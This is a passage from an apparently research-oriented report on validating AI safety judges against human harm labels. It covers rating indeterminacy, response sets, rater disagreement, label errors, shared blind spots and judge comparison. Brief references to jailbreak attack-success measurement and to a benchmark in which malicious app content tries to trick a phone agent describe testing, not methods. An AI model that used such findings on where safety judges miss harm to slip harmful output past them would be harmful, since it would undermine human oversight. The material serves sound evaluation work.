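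Safety researchers already collect data that would suit these models. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning in language models, two AI judges and three people labeled the same 80 examples. The paper reports pairwise agreement, with a judge–human kappa of 0.74 for final responses, and concludes that the judges are a reliable substitute for human labels. Five raters would be enough to estimate each one's error rates and test for some kinds of shared error. But 80 examples spread over 32 possible combinations of labels are too few to do either with much precision, and no rater's labels could serve as a reference standard for the others.

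## Allowing more than one correct label

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake when a rule allows more than one label. Suppose a policy bans "offensive language", as in the first section, and a chatbot quotes a racist slogan while explaining its history to a student. One trained reviewer marks the answer harmful because it contains the slogan, and another marks it harmless because it condemns the slogan. The rule allows both labels, but a latent truth model would treat the disagreement as noise around one true label.

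Guerdan and colleagues call this condition *rating indeterminacy*. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two of its causes. A task is ambiguous if the instructions leave out context that raters need, and vague if they use a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The psychiatrists in the first section disagreed because they took different clinical approaches, which is a separate cause.

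### One choice or every defensible choice

Most validations use forced choice, where each rater must pick exactly one label even if they find both defensible. The researcher then takes a majority vote. The final label records neither the raters' doubt nor the minority's view, so it looks as certain as any other.

Raters can instead mark every label they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. A yes-or-no harm label has three possible response sets: only "harmful", only "not harmful", or both. In an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be worked out from forced choices, even if no rater makes a mistake. A six-to-four vote could come from ten people with firm views, or from ten people who all found both labels defensible, six of whom happened to pick "harmful".

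This matters for validation because a judge may break ties differently from people. The next table adapts an example by Guerdan and colleagues to harm labels for one output. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs.

| | Only "harmful" | Only "not harmful" | Both defensible | Choice if both are defensible | "Harmful" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | not harmful | 40% |
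| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | harmful | 50% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | harmful | 40% |

Under forced choice, Judge Z matches the humans perfectly and Judge W is ten points off. But Judge W's response sets are identical to the humans', and it differs only in how it breaks ties. Judge Z's perfect score is a coincidence, because it never gives "harmful" as the only defensible label, while 40% of the humans do.

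### Scoring two judges on the same output

Suppose ten people label the answer about the racist slogan, and six choose "harmful" and four "not harmful". The researcher then asks them to mark every label they find defensible. Five of the six who chose "harmful" also accept "not harmful", and one of the four who chose "not harmful" also accepts "harmful". So nine of the ten accept "not harmful" and seven accept "harmful", even though "harmful" won the vote.

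Suppose we run two judges ten times each. The strict judge outputs "harmful" every time. The divided judge outputs "harmful" four times and "not harmful" six times, so its most common label is "not harmful".

| Scoring method | Human reference | Strict judge | Divided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | harmful | correct | wrong |
| Match to the distribution of votes | 60% harmful | 40 points off | 20 points off |
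| Defensible if at least 50% accept the label | both labels | correct | correct |
| Defensible if at least 80% accept the label | not harmful | wrong | correct |

The strict judge scores higher than the divided judge against the majority label but lower against the distribution of labels. The two judges tie, or the divided judge scores higher, when they are scored on whether their labels are in the set of defensible labels. The result depends on how many people have to accept a label before it counts as defensible.

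Guerdan and colleagues prefer a score that avoids this cutoff. They ask the judge for response sets too, then compare the share of runs that accept each label with the share of people who accept it. Suppose the strict judge accepts only "harmful" in every run, while the divided judge accepts both labels in eight runs and only "not harmful" in two. The sums of the squared differences are:

strict judge: (1.0 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 0.90

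divided judge: (0.8 − 0.7)² + (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.02

A lower score is better, so the divided judge wins easily.

Checking whether a judge matches the distribution of human labels takes many raters. If six of ten raters choose a label, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 26% to 88% of the population they come from choosing it, so the divided judge's 20-point gap on this output could be chance. Such gaps become meaningful only over many outputs. With three raters per output, a common number, the share choosing a label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

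A majority label can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, judges scored against a pooled label often appear to match or surpass them. Pooling removes some individual variation, so agreement with the pooled label isn't comparable to agreement between two people. The study therefore adds a matched human baseline and reports results separately by level of human consensus. Its tasks included summaries of computer code but no harm labels.

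Membership scoring has the opposite weakness, because accepting either label on every contested output can make the test too easy. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses to an automated jailbreak attack. The evaluators split on 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 that humans had labeled as successful attacks. If a validation gave full credit for either label on those 112, only nine successful attacks would be left to test a judge. Researchers should give this credit only if enough people have marked both labels, because a split between evaluators isn't evidence that both are defensible.

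### What happens when researchers choose a judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 existing rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Most tasks had three to 100 human ratings per item. Each judge rated the items ten times under forced choice and ten times when told to select every option that could reasonably apply.

They then simulated a developer who picks whichever judge agrees best with the human ratings. For each measure of agreement, they checked how well the chosen judge decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how common a property is. In the final version, with nine commercial models as judges, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges picked with the usual forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than those picked with response sets. In an earlier experiment on toxicity, with five models, the gap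 was 34%.

The best judge by the usual measures can be among the worst once the scoring allows for indeterminacy. In a milder case from the guide to Guerdan and colleagues' software, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice.

The rankings don't always change. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge had the best Cohen's kappa and the best prevalence estimate. On a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo was by one measure the best at matching the distribution of human ratings, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

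Guerdan and colleagues attribute these reversals to tie-breaking. They define β as the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. On the fluency task, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. A judge with a β of 0.53 would also accept "fluent" in more than half of the cases where it answers "not fluent".

These experiments have an important limitation. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for people, taken from the range they had measured in judges, and calculated the share of people who would accept the positive label. If p is the share who chose it:

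share who accept "harmful" = p + β(1 − p)

If 40% of people chose "harmful" and β is 0.3, then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% would accept it, so a majority would accept a label that only a minority chose.

The simulation also used the same β for every item in a task, so even if nobody marked an output harmful, the formula would still have 30% of people accepting "harmful". That is implausible for a harmless output such as a soup recipe. The assumption is more reasonable for the toxicity task, where Guerdan and colleagues chose contested comments, but that choice probably makes indeterminacy matter more than it would in ordinary traffic. The experiments show that tie-breaking can change which judge looks best, but how often it does so with real people's response sets is still unknown.

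In the same experiments, about 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to estimate β and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. For developers who have only forced choices, the advice varies. The earlier version recommends KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that depends on which one comes first, but it favors one order in the main text and the other in an appendix. The software guide recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which doesn't depend on the order.

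### Differences between groups of raters

If raters disagreed only out of carelessness, their disagreement would have little to do with who they are. Several large datasets let researchers check this. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In its smaller part, the DICES-350 set discussed in the section on agreement, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The designers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity.

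Low agreement in such a dataset doesn't show that the groups have different views, since people within each group may disagree just as much. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for testing this, based on comparing agreement within a group to the group's agreement with everyone else. Dividing the first by the second gives an index, and a value above 1 suggests a shared perspective.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) applied this index to safety ratings of AI-generated images. Ratings differed by age, gender and ethnicity, and Black raters systematically disagreed with raters from other groups. The index isn't high for every group. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Generation X raters scored 0.233 for agreement among themselves and 0.242 for agreement with others. Their index was 0.97, so knowing that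 a rater belonged to that generation was almost no help in predicting the rater's views.

Five experts rated each of the same images, and on average about four of the five gave the same rating. That agreement could mean that the experts knew more, or that they had learned one interpretation of the guidelines. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns* found that experts and the diverse raters often disagreed about images showing bias, a subject on which personal experience may well count as knowledge. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also found differences between groups and collected raters' written comments, which help to show why they disagreed. These three image studies draw on overlapping data, so they are not independent confirmations.

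In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 user prompts, not model outputs, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. People disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, such as a question about which objects appear most often in academic studies of self-harm.

People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or liberal people gave lower ones. But together these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. So the differences between groups are systematic but small, and a developer can't predict one person's label from a demographic profile. Much of the remaining variation could come from individual judgment or carelessness, and these figures can't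 separate the two.

AI judges are a poor substitute for a varied group of people when the goal is to find contested outputs. *StereoTales* (2026) compared harmfulness ratings from people and from 23 language models for 1,580 stereotypical associations. On a typical association, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. A panel of models would therefore probably miss some contested outputs.

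### A filter still has to block or allow

A filter must either block an output or allow it, which is the most practical objection to multiple labels. Guerdan and colleagues address this with a threshold, τ, and count an output as harmful if at least that share of raters include "harmful" in their response sets. Seven of the ten people accepted "harmful" for the answer about the slogan, so a developer would block it at a τ of 0.5 and allow it at 0.8. A developer of a children's product might prefer 0.2. The researcher can then score a judge by how often its decisions match those based on the threshold.

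This restores a single correct decision for each output, but the developer sets the threshold openly. Under forced choice, the result depends on how each rater breaks ties, which nobody records.

The threshold also changes what a harm rate means. Suppose that 30% of raters mark each of 1,000 outputs harmful. The average human label is 0.30, which is what the corrections in the section on agreement estimate. With a threshold of 0.5, however, none of the outputs counts as harmful, so the harm rate is 0. Both figures are correct, but the first is the average share of raters who mark an output harmful, while the second is the share of outputs that reach the threshold.

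The choice of cutoff can change the measured attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* applied two cutoffs to the same judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff because most scores were near 0 or 10. Developers should therefore fix the cutoff before they see the results, and publish the harm rate at one or two others.

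### When the people harmed are a minority

Averaging over raters can hide the view of the people an output harms. Suppose 100 people rate a message that contains a coded insult, and ten of them belong to the group it targets. Nine of those ten recognize the insult and mark the message harmful, as do five of the other 90, for a total of 14 votes. A judge that labels the message harmless is correct by majority vote, and only 14 percentage points off when scored against the distribution of votes. Response sets don't help, because the 86 people who missed the insult see only one defensible label.

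The 14 know something that the 86 don't, so this isn't really a case of two reasonable readings. Averaging treats what the 14 know as one opinion among many.

One remedy is to calculate the share separately for each group and block an output if any group passes the threshold. This protects the targeted group in the example, where 90% of members marked the message harmful. But it needs far more raters than most datasets have. DICES-350 has about ten people in each of its 12 groups. If 30% of people in every group would mark an output harmful, five or more in a random sample of ten will do so about 15% of the time. With 12 groups, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%, so the rule would usually block an output that most people in every group would not mark harmful. With 100 people per group this would almost never happen, but each output would need 1,200 raters.

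A cheaper approach is to recruit more raters from the groups that a kind of output is likely to affect, and to report their labels separately. One rater who explains a coded insult can correct the others, as on an expert panel.

### Separating mistakes from real ambiguity

Treating every label as a valid perspective can also excuse careless work. A rater who clicks through without reading will often disagree with other raters, and a researcher who accepts all disagreement as legitimate will keep those labels. The DICES researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. They judged 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 unreliable, and *GRASP* left those raters out of its analysis. Excluding raters requires evidence other than their disagreement, such as failed attention checks, or it will remove the minority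 views that the dataset was meant to capture.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, adding rater error barely changed the ranking of judges when the ranking used response sets and the squared-difference score. The errors did distort estimates of how common a property was, mainly when they favored one label. However, the simulated judges differed from people at random, independently of the human errors. The ranking could also change if one judge tends to repeat the raters' mistakes and another doesn't.

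The simplest check is to ask the same raters again. Suppose two raters disagree on 100 outputs and label them again a month later without seeing their first answers. If they now agree on 35, at least one rater changed their label on each of those. Some changes correct slips, but others come from raters who find both labels defensible and chose differently the second time. Asking for response sets in the second round, where raters mark every label they find defensible, helps separate the two, because a rater correcting a slip should accept only the new label. The other 65 disagreements are unlikely to be slips. The raters may read the rule differently, or one may consistently lack a relevant fact, and relabeling can't show which.

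Explanations can help distinguish label errors from reasonable disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items and explained their choices, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. In a second round, every annotator saw all the pairs anonymously, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They didn't have to agree on a final answer. If annotators reject their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. An item probably has more than one defensible label when annotators accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose.

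In harm labeling, explanations would also show whether raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a synthesis would work, or about the policy, such as whether quoting a slur is always offensive. An expert can settle only disagreements about facts. *EVADE* (2025) uses explanations for the same purpose as *VariErr NLI* but has language models write them, which should cost less. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong label, so people still need to check whether the explanation is sound.

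The developer could also test whether an unclear rule caused the disagreement by adding a sentence to the policy that allows quotations for educational purposes, then asking ten new people to label the answer about the slogan. The first vote was six to four. If all ten new people choose "not harmful", the old rule was the problem. If they are still divided, they may disagree about values or facts, or some may not have read the new sentence.

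Guerdan and colleagues recommend clarifying the task before changing the scoring. Where the rule can't settle every case, they suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, so that raters no longer break ties without the data showing it. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item under ordinary forced choice. The judge's prompt needs the revised instructions too, since otherwise the researcher would be scoring the judge against a rule it wasn't given.

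## Who is right when judge and human disagree, and whether they err together

If the policy is clear enough that each output has one correct label, the best way to handle label errors depends on how often the humans are wrong compared with the judge, and on how often both are wrong about the same outputs.

Expert review of the disagreements can show who errs more, even though it can't measure the judge's accuracy. When the only labels are "harmful" and "not harmful", any mistake that the judge and the human share counts once against each of them, so shared mistakes cancel out:

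judge's errors − human's errors = (outputs only the judge got wrong) − (outputs only the human got wrong)

If experts side with the human in 60 of 100 disagreements and with the judge in the other 40, the judge made 20 more mistakes than the human. Cases where both were wrong don't change this difference because they add equally to both totals.

### Which way the disagreements run

Safety studies often skip such a review and report only the direction of the disagreements. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, whose 200 labels filled the table in the first section, concludes that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, under-reports harm, because in 13 of the 14 disagreements the humans called the response unsafe and the judge called it safe. The two authors who labeled the responses hadn't seen any automated labels. If the judge were right every time, they would have marked 13 of 100 safe responses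 unsafe. That would be a high false-alarm rate for two people who settled their differences before finalizing the labels, so the paper is probably right about most of the 13, though it reports no further review of them.

Of four judges compared against the same labels, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the humans most often (93%) and Claude Sonnet 5 least often (82%), which is surprising because Claude is a much newer model. Claude may have applied the rubric differently, made more mistakes or noticed things that the humans missed. A third party would have to review its 36 disagreements with the humans to determine which.

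Other judges err in the opposite direction, at least by the human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take spoken input, had annotators label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 43 responses that the annotators called safe and passed only three that they called unsafe. According to the paper, the judge flagged responses because their topics were alarming, while the annotators recognized that the content was harmless.

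The direction of disagreement can also depend on which human supplies the label. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with two independent clinicians on 50 items. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. According to the paper, several judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Ten responses that humans marked harmful

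*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of responses on which the human labels conflict with nearly every AI judge. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Lee and colleagues used it to train a Llama model to be safer, then looked for harm that Jev had missed. They counted a response as confidently passed if Jev put the chance of harm below 7%. Two people independently labeled 200 responses from the end of training, and ten of the confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final labels.

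GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better where Jev was unsure, catching eight of the nine responses the humans marked harmful.

One explanation is that AI judges share a blind spot. If they learned from similar data, they may all miss the same kind of harm. Another explanation is that the human labels are wrong, and the judges were right to pass at least nine of the ten.

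The human labels are weak evidence for a blind spot. The two annotators agreed little (kappa 0.21), and none of the ten responses got a "harmful" label from both. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator, so the choice of annotator largely determined which responses counted as missed harm. Among 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and another AI judge flagged, eight had a final label of "harmful", but 20 had a "harmful" label from at least one annotator. If the other annotator had been designated, the other 12 would have counted as harmful instead. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' blind spot lies on a boundary that people also find unclear.

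A larger comparison in the same paper has the same problem. On WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that humans had labeled harmful. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of those 30, and another classifier, WildGuard, passed 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have passed about three.

About 14 wrong human labels would explain the overlap with Llama Guard 3, so it is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it looks. If 14 of the 267 responses labeled harmful are really harmless, and both judges confidently passed them, Jev has 16 real misses and Llama Guard 3 has 15, out of 253 harmful responses. They would share about one of those by chance, for a total overlap of 15, as observed. The set contains 1,609 responses, so the humans would have mislabeled only about 1% of the harmless ones, the same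 false-alarm rate as the labelers in the running example.

Specialists could help settle the matter by relabeling the ten responses, mixed with others so that nobody knows which are in dispute. For each response they call harmful, they should name the harm it makes possible. If they mark most of the ten harmful and give specific reasons, the judges probably have a blind spot. Researchers could then give the judges the missing fact, such as the meaning of a slang term, and see whether the verdict changes. If the specialists mark most of the ten harmless, the original labels were wrong. If they are as divided as the annotators were, more than one label may be defensible.

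### When experts review the disagreements

The clearest results come from a related task, judging whether a text is consistent with its source. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of language models label 640 items from existing datasets. Two experts then re-labeled every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. The published percentages imply that the original label was wrong in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%, so the models made about as many mistakes as there were in the original labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the original labels they disagreed with were wrong.

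The share of a judge's apparent mistakes that are really human label errors also depends on how good the judge is, and it grows as the judge improves. In the half-harmful sample with independent errors, the judge and the human disagree on 1,048 outputs, and the human is wrong on 499 of them (48%). With the same human labels but a judge that catches 98% of harmful outputs and passes 99.5% of harmless ones, disagreements drop to about 655, and the human is wrong on 540 of them (82%).

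This has already happened on some benchmarks with checkable answers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two logic datasets. Correcting them raised the accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, 42% to 48% of the errors by the five most accurate models fell on images with suspect labels. Choosing benchmark items because models fail on them also brings in wrong labels. A developer who builds a test set from a judge's apparent mistakes should expect the same problem.

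In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) asked physicians to check label errors that an automated audit had found. The physicians agreed with the audit in all seven reviews. This is encouraging, but seven out of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which medical experts and an AI judge disagreed about an answer. The judge relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer and often missed errors of context, while the experts paid more attention to clinically relevant mistakes.

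The way researchers classify disagreements over harm labels can rule out the possibility that the humans were wrong. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five language models with that of three people on 500 responses, and the two votes differed on harm in 39 cases. The paper attributes 24 of these to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and five to genuine model errors, so it attributes none to human error.

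### Label errors in safety datasets

Five reviewers checked all of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' actions. They changed only five of the main safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 of the more detailed labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure or the resulting harm. The reviewers changed a label when the evidence didn't adequately support it. This is a more lenient test than labeling each item from scratch, so some doubtful labels may have survived.

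Errors can also concentrate in one category. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audited safety benchmarks for models that handle images. A blinded check raised doubts about the labels in an "offensive" category, but removing that category hardly changed the study's main result. A human check covered only 20 items, too few to estimate an error rate for each category.

Sometimes the human is right and the recorded label is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that converted reviewers' feedback on contracts into reference labels. If a particular piece of text was missing from the record, the software marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. When an AI agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, the judge scored its answer as a false alarm. Researchers should check that the dataset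 records what labelers decided before blaming them for an error.

Content moderation offers a more direct comparison, because policy experts can label a set of items and score both people and models against those labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) did this for a system that labels images and videos, and found that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human moderators', in relative terms. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), professional reviewers outperformed every model on F1, a score that combines the share of violations a labeler finds with the share of its flags that are correct. But on content about death, injury and military conflict, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well behind the frontier, found 95% of violations, compared with 96% for the reviewers.

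Such results show only that people and models make a similar number of mistakes, not that they make the same ones. Researchers also have to compare people and models on equal terms. Once *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* used its matched human baseline and corrected for selection effects, humans led overall on all three of its benchmarks.

### How people and judges come to share errors

Nahum and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often a model trained on human labels repeats the labelers' mistakes. They tested DeBERTa, a small language model trained on data from the same datasets, on 640 items. When they corrected the 84 wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Accuracy could fall only if the model had matched more of the wrong labels than it contradicted, and a drop of three percentage points implies that it matched about 52. If its errors had been independent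 of the labelers' errors, a model with 73% accuracy would have matched about 23.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83, which implies that it repeated only about ten of the wrong labels. But this comparison favors GPT-4, because it was one of the models whose disagreements determined which labels the experts reviewed.

Training data can also cause shared errors when researchers misread what a label means. PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, marks the safer of two responses, which may still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe. A judge trained to treat all preferred responses as safe would learn to accept harmful ones, and a test set made from the same labels would count those errors as correct.

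Humans can also copy the judge. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of refusals by AI agents, an annotator first classified 30 records with the judge's label visible and agreed with all 30. When the annotator had to answer before seeing the label, they disagreed with the judge three times.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 410 people gave more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, with and without suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, and they felt more confident but weren't faster. When the researchers evaluated the model against these people's answers, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. Hiding the judge's verdict doesn't remove this risk entirely, because crowd workers increasingly use language models for help, as Nahum and colleagues note.

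Surface features could mislead people and judges separately. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether AI evaluators favor responses that contain apologies, citations or offers to help with something else. These features often accompany safe answers, but adding them doesn't make a harmful answer safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that such features, particularly apologies, changed evaluators' safety preferences by up to 98%. Eiras and colleagues found that changing an output's style could raise the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 0.24.

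A polite tone or a disclaimer might mislead people as well as AI judges, because people are prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences their opinion of another. These experiments tested only AI evaluators. In *SARSteer*, a surface cue misled the judge but not the human annotators. Researchers could test for a shared effect by giving people and judges the same harmful answers with and without a disclaimer, showing each person only one version of each answer.

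### How much the errors overlap

There is good evidence that AI models share errors with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and disagreement among the human raters, and says its data can't separate them.

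However, safety judges don't all make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. Judges could still agree on their most confident mistakes while disagreeing about borderline cases.

Overlap between AI judges doesn't show that they share errors with people. To measure whether they do, researchers need items with a trusted answer that doesn't come from the labelers being tested. Such measurements are hard to find for harm labels, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed.

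In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people and models found different questions difficult. People scored lowest on math and algorithms (76%) and highest on questions about images (84%), while models scored 98% on math and algorithms and 83% on images. The human and model percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the people who gave them, not to faulty questions or answer keys. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that only three solved, which is roughly what we would expect if people and models erred independently.

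*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often failed in similar ways on everyday questions about cause and effect, where changing one word could reverse the correct answer. The human mistakes were too consistent for inattention or guessing to explain them fully.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) also suggests that people and AI judges find some of the same items hard. Two human annotators disagreed about an answer's correctness in 27% of cases where two AI judges disagreed, but in about 3% of cases where the judges agreed. The AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors and often rejected valid alternative answers. Disagreement between people is an imperfect measure of their errors, though, because they can agree on a wrong answer or disagree when one of them is right.

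The overlap between human and judge errors on harm labels probably varies by subject. A judge with more chemistry knowledge than the labelers may catch dangerous instructions that they miss, while both may misread sarcasm. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality control method for cases where humans and AI agree. The method considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that they share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

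### Comparing two judges

Developers often only need to know which of two judges is better. Errors in the reference labels matter less for this comparison than for measuring each judge's exact accuracy, because they often lower both scores by similar amounts.

Suppose one judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and another catches 80%, and both pass 98% of harmless ones. The table shows how they would score against the human labels in the half-harmful sample. In the last two rows, "shares the humans' misses" means that the judge also passes every harmful output the humans missed.

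| | Sensitivity, stronger judge | Sensitivity, weaker judge | Specificity, stronger judge | Specificity, weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both judges err independently of the humans | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Both share the humans' misses | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Only the weaker judge shares the humans' misses | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

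In the second and third rows, the gap in sensitivity stays close to the true ten points. In the last row, the gap almost disappears, and the weaker judge seems to raise far fewer false alarms. This happens because catching harm that the humans missed counts as an error, and missing it counts as a correct answer. Most developers would therefore choose the weaker judge.

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. In realistic settings, an imperfect reference caused relatively little bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. Strong bias occurred only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. Odds ratios, however, were biased even when errors were uncorrelated. In the example above,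 the stronger judge's diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in a single number, is 2.25 times the weaker judge's, but with independent errors it appears to be only 1.9 times.

Menten and Lesaffre also compared two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, using real data. When they treated microscopic examination of tissue as a perfect reference, one of their models estimated the tests' specificities at 78.3% and 81.5%. In a version that allowed for errors in the reference, the estimates were 91.0% and 94.1%. Both were almost 13 points higher, but the difference between the tests barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.1 points.

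The comparison is less robust when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.5%, only 31% of the humans' "harmful" labels are correct, so a ten-point gap in sensitivity shrinks to about three points. A difference in false alarm rates can then reverse the ranking. If the weaker judge flags 7% of harmless outputs and the stronger judge flags 2%, the weaker judge's apparent sensitivity is 0.297, slightly above the stronger judge's 0.294, even though all the errors are independent.

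Both judges should also be validated against the same reference. In another of Menten and Lesaffre's simulations, studies of the two tests tended to use different reference standards, and treating those standards as perfect caused substantial bias. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so a correction for random noise wouldn't have revealed the problem. Two papers that validated their judges with different labelers therefore can't show which judge is better.

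Shared errors are a particular risk when a developer compares a judge trained on human labels with a general-purpose model. In Nahum and colleagues' study, DeBERTa scored higher than GPT-4 on the original labels (AUC 0.84 against 0.81) but lower on the corrected labels (0.80 against 0.93). The original labels favored DeBERTa, which had learned from similar ones, while the corrected labels favored GPT-4 because the experts reviewed only items whose labels had been disputed by a group of models that included GPT-4. The true gap may lie between the two results.

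### Tests that would settle these questions

Reviewing some of the outputs on which judge and human agree would measure shared errors directly, but a small review shows little. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, re-checked 40 verdicts and found no disagreements. According to the paper, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would have required about 300 items without a disagreement. The reviewer was also another AI model, so both models could have made the same mistakes.

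Reviewers should record who was wrong, and why, for each disputed output. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students sorted 250 rejected answers by whether the error was in the benchmark, the grading or the model's answer. Two students reviewed 196 of the answers and chose different categories for 56, which a third review settled. In 53 of those, one student attributed the error to the benchmark and the other didn't. The students saw a preliminary review by an AI, which may have influenced them. A harm study could use the same method without the AI review and add a category for outputs with more than one defensible label.

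Some harms can be identified without relying on anyone's opinion. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests whether malicious content in an app can trick an AI agent that operates a phone. A program inspects the phone's final state, and an AI judge decides only the cases that this check can't resolve. An expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the malicious content, and the expert and the judge did not systematically disagree about whether it had started a risky action.

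Researchers could also have people and AI judges label the cases that the program can resolve, without showing them its result. This would reveal the errors each makes and how many they share. The same approach works for code that researchers can run safely in isolation, but not for hateful messages or bad advice about self-harm, where no program can determine the correct label.

Planted items cover more kinds of harm. Specialists write or select outputs whose correct labels they can establish, and researchers mix them into the ordinary labeling work. These should include harmful outputs that look innocent and harmless ones that look alarming. A deliberately impossible item can also reveal a faulty scoring process. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a test case that accidentally required an AI agent to report an ordinary period as a serious contract violation. No honest evaluation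 could pass it, so a perfect score on the whole test would be a warning sign.

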